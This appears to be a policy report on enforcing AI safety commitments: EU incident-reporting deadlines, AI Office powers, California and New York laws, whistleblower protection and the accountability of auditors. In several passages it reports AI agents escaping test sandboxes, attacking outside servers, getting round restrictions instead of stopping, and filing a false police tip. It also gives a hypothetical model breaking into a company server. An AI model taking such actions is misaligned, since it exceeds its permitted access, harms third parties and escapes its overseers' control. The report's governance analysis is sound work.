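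Homewood and colleagues warn that a company eager to resume work may adopt an inadequate correction. Somebody who didn't design the correction should therefore test it, perhaps by asking a research engineer to try to take the reserved chips. Seeing the next few tests take place on time would be weaker evidence that the correction works. If the old arrangement failed one time in five, there would still be a 64% chance (0.8^2) that the next two tests would happen on time under it, and a 33% chance that the next five would.

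### Reporting deadlines under the EU Code

Under Commitment 9 of the EU Code, developers report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The commitment covers a model's entire life, including development, so an incident during internal testing can count. The deadline for the initial report depends on the harm:

| Harm to which the model directly or indirectly led | Initial report due |
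|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Within 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | Within 5 days |
| A person's death | Within 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | Within 15 days |

The deadlines run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved, or that it was reasonably likely to have been. They are in calendar days, unlike some of the Code's other deadlines, and allow delay only in exceptional circumstances.

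The initial report must give the dates of the incident, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the available material on its role. It must also explain what the developer has done or intends to do, and what it recommends the authorities do. The report must note anything the developer doesn't yet know. Until the incident is resolved, the developer sends an intermediate report at least every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days of resolution. It adds a root cause analysis, which includes the inputs the model received and any safeguards that failed. It also describes any related patterns the developer has detected since release, such as near misses.

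Suppose the 1,500-person developer has promised to keep its cyberattack tests off the internet, but an engineer leaves a connection open. On Monday 1 March 2027 a model under test uses it to break into a software company's server and copy customer files. The timetable would be:

| Date | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March | A security analyst sees the traffic and thinks the test probably caused it | The five-day period begins |
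| 8 March | Logs confirm the model's role | No new period begins |
| 9 March | The developer sends the initial report | It meets the deadline |
| 6 April | The investigation continues | An intermediate report is due |
| 20 April | The developer has helped the victim, isolated its tests and reassessed the risk | The incident is resolved |
| 19 June | Sixty days have passed since resolution | The final report is due |

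If the developer counted from the confirmation on 8 March, it might wait until 13 March and be four days late. Closing the connection on 4 March alone wouldn't resolve the incident, because the Code also requires the developer to repair the harm where possible and to assess and reduce the related systemic risk.

The skipped test on day 40 has no such deadline because it led to none of the listed harms, so the developer would cover it in its next framework assessment. If the connection had stayed open for a week without the model using it, that might count as a near miss under the Code. A near miss has no reporting deadline of its own, but it can require the developer to reassess its framework or update its Model Report. Some staff may hesitate to report incidents because they think reporting implies guilt, so a developer should tell them that, under the Code's recitals, it is not an admission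 of wrongdoing.

California's deadlines cover fewer events. Its law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model generally counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the hypothetical break-in might not qualify.

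### Anthropic's false police tip

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders.

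The police site had marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic called the overall impact minimal. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

The EU deadlines might not have helped the police. They start only when the developer becomes aware of an incident, so a company that takes two months to notice can still report on time. A tip that went to spam probably wouldn't count as serious harm either. A developer's own code can fill both gaps. It can require staff to check every day for actions that models have taken on outside systems, and to tell the affected party within, say, two days of finding one, however slight the harm.

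The case also shows why a search for similar faults should be broad. Anthropic's transcript search after the July cybersecurity incidents covered unreleased models, but Haiku 4.5 had been on the market since 2025. In its September assessment of those incidents, Anthropic judged the misbehaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The actions disclosed in October were of a different kind, and a search for sandbox escapes could easily have missed a model filling in a web form through an authorised connection.

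### How much to publish

The EU Code doesn't require developers to publish their incident reports. Homewood and colleagues set out four options for publishing the results of a compliance review, and a company could use them for a single breach as well:

| What the company publishes | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Employees and managers may be more open with the reviewer | Outsiders gain no assurance |
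| A statement that a review took place | The company gains some credit at little security risk | It faces little outside pressure to fix anything |
| A summary report | Outsiders learn the main findings | They may suspect the company of leaving out the worst ones |
| A detailed report with planned corrections | The company has a strong reason to comply | Redactions may look arbitrary, and internal approval can be slow |

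Nuclear power plants use the second option. Their industry association keeps its reviews confidential, but a plant can announce that one took place. To reduce bias, Homewood and colleagues suggest that the reviewer write any summary, as often happens in finance. Under their more ambitious option, only the overall result is published, and business customers, industry bodies and governments receive the summary privately. Under the comprehensive option, the summary is published, and the same groups receive a fuller version in confidence.

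After a serious breach, a developer should at least publish the requirement it broke, the correction, and the date by which someone will verify the correction. Outsiders can ask on that date whether the work is finished. The developer can withhold details that would help an attacker until it has fixed the vulnerability.

Publishing only selected cases can backfire. According to Xinhua, California's complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singled out the company over a problem every major AI developer has identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports. A developer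 could avoid this kind of dispute by publishing the total number of breaches and incidents at each grade, even if it describes only some of them.

The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro's missing model card, mentioned earlier, was about timing. Google released the model on 25 March 2025. It said this version was experimental and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. It published a short card in mid-April, about three weeks later, and no authority penalised it. Google's distinction might be reasonable for a trial with a few hundred testers, but the public could already use Gemini 2.5 Pro. A control should therefore define "release" as the first day on which people outside the company and its contracted testers can use the model, whatever the company calls that version.

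### Staff who report breaches

A developer learns of many breaches only if an employee reports them. Reports should go to someone outside the employee's chain of command, such as the chief audit executive, or to the board committee if they concern that person. California's law requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, to give the person who made a report monthly updates, and to share reports with officers and directors at least quarterly.

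Employees also need protection from retaliation. The EU Code's indicator on retaliation covers dismissal, demotion, legal action, bad evaluations and a hostile working environment, but only for people who give information to the "competent authorities". California's law protects certain safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to act. Neither names an outside evaluator, such as METR, among those who can receive a protected report.

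This gap matters in the dispute over safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details.

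The researchers denied mishandling information. Korbak said he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack, but that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and the researchers said in their letter that he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believed that OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In the letter, the researchers also warned that the company's communications about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak freely.

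Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and which policy OpenAI applied. Both could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an evaluator. Five weeks later, OpenAI agreed to give METR access to its largest reinforcement learning run, so it was still willing to work with METR. That agreement doesn't show whether OpenAI treated the researchers fairly, and its remaining staff may have become more cautious with evaluators either way.

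The fired OpenAI safety researchers wrote to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council after losing their jobs, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). A developer could involve its oversight body earlier by requiring the board committee to examine the evidence before managers dismiss anyone who has reported a breach or worked with an outside reviewer in the past year. The committee would need to decide quickly, perhaps within five days, and managers could suspend the employee's access to sensitive files in the meantime.

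The contract with the reviewer should also specify what employees can share and name a person who will answer questions about unclear cases within a day. An employee who follows that person's answer shouldn't face discipline for it, even if the company later decides the answer was wrong.

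## Giving enforcement to a public authority or an approved body

A developer that ignores its own breach procedure mostly risks embarrassment. A code becomes enforceable when an outside body can demand evidence of compliance and penalize a developer that refuses to provide it or fails to comply. The EU set legal duties for developers and lets them use a code to show that they meet those duties. California and New York passed laws that require developers to follow the frameworks they publish. European data protection law assigns some compliance checks to private bodies that the state approves and can disqualify, and several American proposals would do the same for AI.

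### The AI Office's powers

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It acts mainly through the AI Office and has four powers:

| Article | Power | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and other information | The request states its legal basis, purpose and deadline |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, directly or through independent experts | The information already gathered is insufficient, or the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk |
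| 93 | Require a developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | An order to reduce a systemic risk needs an evaluation that raised serious concern |
| 101 | Fine the developer | The developer acted intentionally or negligently and has had a chance to respond |

According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*, the power to request information covers the documents that the Act requires developers to draw up and any additional information needed to assess compliance. In the invented training run, that could include the test register and the compute log.

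Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office must consult the AI Board before it evaluates a model. It can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about internal tests and safeguards. It can do the same before ordering corrective measures, and under *Article 93* the Commission can make any commitments the developer offers in that dialogue binding and close the matter. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour.

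*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission, when evaluating a model, ask for its weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, so managers could not follow an evaluation through the access records. The outside reviewers described earlier had to negotiate for much less.

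When the Commission appoints independent experts, it must consider their contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months, though a recent contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce all made agreements with developers in 2026, so the Commission may have to choose between experts with recent ties to the industry and experts who know less about frontier models.

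#### Fines and urgent orders

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €2 billion could owe €60 million. The fixed sum is larger for developers with a turnover below €500 million. A 40-person firm with a turnover of €40 million could in theory owe €15 million, or 37.5% of its turnover, although the Act requires fines to be proportionate.

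Christoph gives a lower maximum fine of 1% for developers that ignore a request for information or refuse access to a model. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 101* has no lower maximum, so a developer could be fined as much for withholding a compute log as for breaching a safety duty.

Before fining a developer, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission must impose any fine within five years of the conduct. Each formal request for information restarts that period, but the total cannot exceed ten years, excluding time spent in court. The EU Code's requirement to keep technical documentation for at least ten years after release fits this timetable well.

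The Commission can also order interim measures before it opens proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and it finds a prima facie infringement of the Act. These measures can include keeping a model off the market.

### How signing the EU Code changes a developer's position

A developer that signs the Code is still subject to all of these powers, and the Code is only one way to show compliance with the Act. But Christoph reports that, under the Commission's guidelines, signatories will receive more trust, while other developers can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail.

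The Commission must also take a developer's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, but Article 101 doesn't specify whether those commitments raise or lower the amount. Presumably a developer would benefit from having kept most of its commitments, but not from having signed the Code and then ignored it.

Signing also gives the AI Office something definite to check. If the 1,500-person developer has signed, the AI Office should already have the developer's framework, including the trigger points it chose, and can ask for the five test records the framework implies. If a developer hasn't signed, the AI Office would first have to find out how the company tests its models during training, and then argue about whether that testing is enough.

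### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. This date is probably more reliable than the 29 August given in some later coverage, because Mätzler's firm represents AI providers in the EU and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported the requests on 26 August.

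Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received questions about safety and security, but she did not name them. Some providers did not receive questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

The questions covered:

- how developers protect their models, both digitally and physically, against theft by people or by AI
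- how much access they give to outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor the use of a model after release

Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. These included developers that had not published the required summary of their training data. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal analysis, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the recipients of the August requests but notes that the Commission has not published a full list.

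In October it became clearer who had received the safety questions. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about two incidents that summer. In one, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and in the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. These may be the same requests that Virkkunen mentioned in August, since she described them in much the same terms.

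Press reports up to early December describe no formal evaluation, corrective order or fine. This does not necessarily mean that enforcement is weak. Christoph points out that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of gaining powers under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year.

### Staff and political pressure

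In July 2026 the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The official said the Commission had proposed another 38 staff for enforcement, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people.

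Assigning a team like METR's at Anthropic to each of the six White House signatories would take about as many people as the AI Office has in its whole safety team. The office can draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, but it will still have to choose its cases. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for early enforcement, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

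The Commission also faces pressure from the US government. After it announced that it would fine Google €890 million under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would face serious consequences. A large fine on an American AI developer would probably bring a similar response, so the Commission might prefer binding commitments to a penalty.

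### How the AI Office hears about breaches

With so few inspectors, the AI Office depends heavily on what other people report. It has opened three channels:

| Channel | Who can use it | Subject | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower Tool | People with a professional connection to a provider | Models and some AI systems | Yes |
| Complaint Tool | Any person or organisation | AI systems that the AI Office supervises | No |
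| Downstream channel | Companies that build AI systems on someone else's model | The provider of that model | No |

The whistleblower tool is the oldest of the three channels. It dates from November 2025, and its users include employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). People using the other two channels must identify themselves, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*.

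An engineer who knew about the test skipped on day 40 should therefore use the whistleblower tool. A safety campaigner who suspected the same breach would have no obvious channel. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that general complaints must concern an AI system under the AI Office's direct supervision, and a model still in training may not qualify. The campaigner could still write to the AI Office, but would have no formal right to complain.

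Critics argue that the AI Office relies too much on companies' own announcements. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had heard about the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. OpenAI did notify the AI Office of that attack, so the office did not rely on the blog post alone. But the strength of the criticism depends largely on whether OpenAI did so before or after the public announcement.

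A later case supports Benifei better. In September, outside security researchers disclosed that in May OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online library of software packages. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI also hadn't reported an incident in which its agents used a German-language website as a makeshift discussion forum. OpenAI said the agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it couldn't confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws.

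Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty to report "serious incidents" narrowly. The Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be, so this doesn't prove a breach, but it shows the weakness of letting the developer decide whether the regulator needs to know. To test that judgement, the AI Office could ask for a list of every incident the developer considered and decided not to report, with the reasons.

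### Models that are not yet on the market

The AI Office's powers are least certain during training, when an early check would do the most good. According to the text reproduced in Springlex's *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Huxiu argues that the definitions of "provider" and "placing on the market" also support this exclusion. On that reading, the duties to test a model, secure it and report serious incidents begin only when the developer puts it on the market, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

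Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers a model that escapes from testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) both describe the doubts. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) considers the Hugging Face attack reportable but warns that future incidents may not be.

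Under the Act's recital 97, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, but the recital also repeats the exclusion for research and development. A recital can help a court interpret an article but can't override it, so the exclusion seems the stronger argument for a model that has never left the laboratory. It is weaker for a new version of a model that the developer already sells, because that developer is clearly a provider with continuing duties.

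On this reading, the Code is broader than the Act because signatories promise to run lighter evaluations throughout a model's life, including before release. But the Commission can fine a developer only for breaking the Act or refusing a lawful request, so a signatory might break a promise about training without risking a penalty.

In the hypothetical run, the AI Office would probably struggle to intervene on day 60, when the auditor finds the gap. After the release on day 160, it could ask for the records of the whole run and consider whether the developer had properly assessed the model it was selling. If the developer abandoned the model, the AI Office might never have a clear right to see those records.

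Interim measures don't fully solve the problem, because the Commission can keep a model off the market only if it sees an apparent infringement. If the duties begin with release, it's unclear what the developer of an unreleased model has infringed, though refusing to answer an earlier request might qualify. Until a court settles the matter, a developer's own committee and outside reviewers will have to do most of the checking during training.

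### American laws that bind a developer to its own framework

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, sets few safety standards itself. It requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. A developer counts as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million and it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Planned computing also counts, so a developer with enough revenue would be covered from the first day of a run planned to use 2 × 10^26 operations.

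This makes California's law easier to apply to training than the EU's. If the developer promised in its framework to run a test at each doubling of compute, skipping the test on day 40 would be a violation even if it never released the model. The framework must also cover risks from using models inside the company, and the developer regularly sends summaries of its assessments of those risks to the state's emergency services office.

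Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which reach $1 million per violation. For a developer with revenue of $10 billion, the EU's 3% fine would be $300 million. If leaving a training cluster idle costs $2 million a day, a two-day pause to run the missing test would cost $4 million, four times the maximum penalty for skipping it. The $1 million penalty alone would not make the pause worthwhile financially, though bad publicity or a private lawsuit could.

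The law also creates a perverse incentive to write vague frameworks, because violations of a precise one are easier to prove. A cautious lawyer might replace "at each doubling" with "at appropriate intervals". SB 53 limits this by specifying topics that a framework must address, but developers still set most of their own thresholds. Because the law creates no inspectorate and doesn't require an outside audit, the attorney general depends on published documents, incident reports and whistleblowers, at least until there is enough suspicion to investigate.

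By early December 2026, California had not announced any penalties under SB 53, despite The Midas Project's two allegations against OpenAI. The state's November lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack relies on other laws. Those laws may have suited the facts better because SB 53 defines a loss-of-control incident narrowly.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has yet enforced it. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought it close to California's law and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

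The amended act adds an office within New York's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers, who must report safety incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general brings any court case. If the state gives it enough technical staff, a specialist office could notice a vague framework or a missing report much sooner than a general prosecutor could.

| | EU | California | New York |
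|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Duties in the AI Act, with the Code as one way to show compliance | The developer's own framework, plus reporting duties | The developer's own framework, plus reporting duties |
| Enforcer | European Commission, mainly through the AI Office | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
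| Models in training | Disputed | Yes, where the framework covers training | Yes, where the framework covers training |
| Action by early December 2026 | Requests for information | No announced penalty under SB 53 | Not yet in force |

Other states may go further. According to Huxiu, a new Illinois law explicitly covers development. Huxiu adds that the main disclosure duties in state laws still depend on deployment, and that states control training mostly indirectly, through assessments of internal use and yearly outside audits.

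#### Proposals in Congress

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three federal proposals that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Under Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, the regulator would arrange evaluations but would have no binding federal safety standards to enforce. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could presumably check compliance during training. None of the three was law in early December 2026, and none would override stronger state laws.

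### Private bodies that the state approves

A government can also approve private organisations to check compliance, while keeping the power to withdraw its approval. The AI Act already uses this approach for some high-risk AI systems, such as certain kinds of facial recognition. National authorities designate "notified bodies" to assess these systems. The bodies must be independent of the companies whose systems they assess (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Notified bodies don't check developers' compliance with the EU Code.

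#### Monitoring bodies under the GDPR

The closest model for a code of conduct is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Under Article 40, an industry association can write a code on how its members handle personal data and submit it to a data protection authority for approval. The code must include a way for a separate body to monitor the members that sign up.

To gain accreditation under Article 41, that body must show the authority that it is independent, knows the subject and has no conflict of interest. It also needs procedures for deciding which companies can join, reviewing their compliance and handling complaints from the public.

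If a member breaks the code, the monitoring body must take appropriate action, which can include suspending or excluding the member, and tell the data protection authority what it did and why. The authority can still investigate and fine the member. The authority must revoke the body's accreditation if the body no longer meets the conditions or if its actions break the GDPR. A monitoring body that fails to act against members' breaches can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

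The EU Cloud Code of Conduct, which covers companies that store and process other firms' data, is a working example. In 2021 the Belgian data protection authority approved the code and accredited a private organisation, SCOPE Europe, to monitor compliance with it.

The EU Code for AI has no equivalent body. Such a body could check training records against each signatory's framework and send the AI Office only the serious cases, which would help an office with 38 safety staff. The body's power to suspend members would matter only if membership were valuable. A suspended AI developer would lose the Commission's extra trust and face more requests for information, but it could keep selling its models. Business customers might react more strongly if their contracts required suppliers to remain in good standing.

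The GDPR model is also meant for a large industry with a central association. There are only a few frontier developers, so a monitoring body that depended on members' fees would need the kind of protected funding described earlier before it could afford to exclude one.

#### Independent verification organisations

Some American proposals would rely on competing private regulators. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the law professor Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators.

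California bill SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed a voluntary version. The state would approve private organisations, now usually called independent verification organisations, based on their plans for testing models and monitoring developers. It could withdraw approval if an organisation lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. Under an early draft, developers of certified models would have had a defence against lawsuits over personal injury or property damage.

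Supporters argue that private organisations can pay the salaries that AI specialists command and update their tests faster than a legislature can amend a law. They add that several organisations could try different methods, that officials would need to supervise only those organisations rather than every training run, and that the legal defence would give developers a reason to volunteer. These are good arguments given how few inspectors the AI Office has, although private organisations would recruit from the same small pool of specialists.

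Critics worry most about letting developers choose which approved body checks them. Suppose three approved bodies catch 90%, 60% and 30% of breaches. If the state assigned developers to them at random, they would catch 60% on average. If every developer with something to hide chose the weakest body, it would catch only 30% of their breaches. The pollution auditors in Gujarat had government certificates, but many still filed false reports when the plants chose and paid them. State approval is therefore unlikely to be enough while developers choose and pay the body that checks them.

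The other main objection is to the legal defence that certification would give developers. An injured person might lose a case because a private organisation had made a mistake, and developers would have less reason to take precautions beyond what certification required. A legislature could reduce these problems by treating certification only as evidence of reasonable care, not as a complete defence, and by denying any benefit to a developer that withheld records from its verifier.

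## Holding the oversight body to account

In the invented training run, an internal auditor finds the skipped test on day 60 because company rules require the auditor to compare the register with the compute log every 30 days. If the auditor had skipped that comparison, the missing test would have stayed hidden until at least day 90. An oversight body can neglect its work just as an evaluation team can, so whoever sets up the body has to decide who will check that it does its work.

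### Four duties

An oversight body has to do its work, report honestly, stay independent and keep within its remit. It can meet some of these duties while failing others, and checking each one requires different evidence.

The easiest thing to check is whether the oversight body did its work. A 100-day training run calls for three monthly comparisons, so the board committee's secretary can count the dated copies. An outside reviewer can provide a list of the records it opened.

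Honesty is harder to judge, because someone has to compare the report with the underlying evidence. The pollution auditors in Gujarat submitted their reports, and only back-checks showed how many were false.

A reviewer's payments, shareholdings, job offers and friendships are evidence of how independent the reviewer is. They indicate how much temptation the reviewer faced, but not whether the reviewer reported honestly or reached the right conclusions.

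An oversight body can overstep its remit, for example if an auditor starts granting exceptions. It can also do less than its remit requires, perhaps because the developer has persuaded it to drop an awkward question. The charter or contract defines the remit, so a vague one makes the body's duty to keep to its remit almost impossible to enforce.

These duties can conflict, because anyone who can remove an overseer for careless work can usually also remove it for unwelcome findings. The table shows who holds that power under typical arrangements. A charter or contract can change most of these arrangements.

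| Body | Who appoints it | Who can remove it | Who sees its work | Who can challenge its findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board committee | The board, whose members shareholders or a trust elect | The board, within the limits of the charter | The full board, and the public if the committee publishes | Executives and other directors |
| Internal audit | The board committee | The board committee | The committee and any outside reviewer | The managers it audits, with the committee deciding |
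| Outside reviewer | The developer | The developer, by ending or not renewing the contract | The developer, and the public after redactions | The developer before publication, and other experts afterwards |
| Approved private body | The state approves it and developers choose it | The state, by withdrawing approval | The state and the developer | The developer, by complaining to the state |
| AI Office | The European Commission | The Commission, which Parliament can dismiss only as a whole | The Commission, and EU auditors in part | The developer, in the EU courts |

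The outside reviewer is in the weakest position, because the developer it examines controls almost everything in its row of the table. The position of board committees varies by company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware have some power over OpenAI's committee, while founders and employees may be able to amend the trust that elects most of Anthropic's board.

### The regress argument

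If a developer's account of its own conduct isn't credible until somebody checks it, the oversight body's account would seem to need checking too, as would the account of whoever checks that body. On this view, adding overseers only moves the problem, because the chain of checks either never ends or ends with a body that nobody checks.

The argument overlooks differences in motive. A developer gains from releasing a model on time, whereas an official on a fixed salary doesn't, so the official's unchecked word is more trustworthy. The economist Leonid Hurwicz, who devoted his 2007 Nobel lecture to the problem, thought the chain could end with people who enforce rules because they believe in them. But a charter can't easily ensure that officials have such beliefs. Five other replies are more practical.

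Repeat checks can make a report reliable enough for outsiders to act on, even if it is not certain. Suppose developers commit 100 breaches and each reviewer catches 60% of those that remain undetected. The first reviewer would leave 40, the second 16, and the third about six.

This works only if the reviewers miss breaches for unrelated reasons. Suppose instead that 20 of the breaches are invisible to every reviewer because the developers withheld the records. The first reviewer still finds 60, or 75% of the 80 visible ones. At the same rate, 25 breaches would remain undetected after a second reviewer and about 21 after a third. Adding more reviewers could never reduce that number below 20. After the second reviewer, better access to records would therefore achieve more than additional reviewers.

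Oversight bodies can also check one another. An outside reviewer can test the internal auditors' work, the board committee can test the reviewer's, and a regulator can ask for both sets of papers. No body is then above all the others, but each knows that someone outside its control may find its mistakes.

American accountants relied on a form of peer review for about 25 years, with the large audit firms reviewing one another's quality controls. None of the largest firms ever failed a review. Shortly after the energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, Deloitte gave a clean report to Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. Deloitte had reviewed Andersen's general system of quality controls, not its audit of Enron. But firms also have an obvious reason to be lenient if their rivals will later review them.

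AI evaluators have similar connections. Bak-Coleman points out that a METR board member was earlier a founding adviser to Transluce. Developers can also have a financial interest in their rivals' reviewers. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. According to Bak-Coleman, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard would require Goodfire to disclose any stake Anthropic still holds, but does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling an evaluator. The public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

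Cotra argues that if a reviewer publishes its evidence, outsiders with the expertise can check its reasoning. They still have to trust the reviewer not to lie, but they don't have to trust its judgement on difficult scientific questions. Publication would also make it harder for developers to get away with hiring an overly friendly reviewer.

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack came fairly close to this ideal. METR published an appendix on its methods, but not the prompts or code. Its November assessment of Anthropic was much further from the ideal, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Publication therefore helps least with secret material, which is why a developer needs an outside reviewer. Readers also learn nothing about records the reviewer never opened, unless the reviewer lists them.

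Legal liability gives auditors a reason to be careful, because investors can sue an auditor that approves false accounts. But liability comes late and can harm people who weren't at fault. Arthur Andersen had about 85,000 staff worldwide before the Enron scandal. Many clients and employees left after prosecutors charged the firm in March 2002, and a jury convicted it of obstructing justice that June. The firm collapsed, and the Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later.

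An AI reviewer normally has a contract only with the developer, so an outsider who is harmed might have no claim against the reviewer. If the law did allow such claims, a small nonprofit might refuse the work or qualify its conclusions so heavily that they were useless. A sensible compromise would make reviewers liable for deliberate or reckless falsehoods but not for honest errors of judgement.

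The chain of oversight can end with a public authority that answers to legislators, courts and voters. None of them supervises it closely, but a developer would struggle to control all three at once. Two American industries show that such an authority's effectiveness depends heavily on what it inspects.

### Inspecting auditors after Enron

In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Andersen, $52 million, of which $27 million was for work other than the audit. Congress responded to the Enron scandal with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. Audit firms had been reviewing each other's audits of public companies, and the act replaced this system with inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit corporation. The Securities and Exchange Commission appoints the board's members and approves its rules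 and budget. Most of the board's money comes from a levy on listed companies and brokers, so an audit firm can't punish it by withholding fees.

The board inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and most others at least once every three years. Inspectors choose some audits because they look risky and others at random. They read the auditors' working papers and question the team, concentrating on difficult areas such as how a company counted its revenue. The firm can respond before the board publishes its report, which doesn't name the clients. The board keeps criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret for 12 months and publishes them only if the firm fails to fix them in that time.

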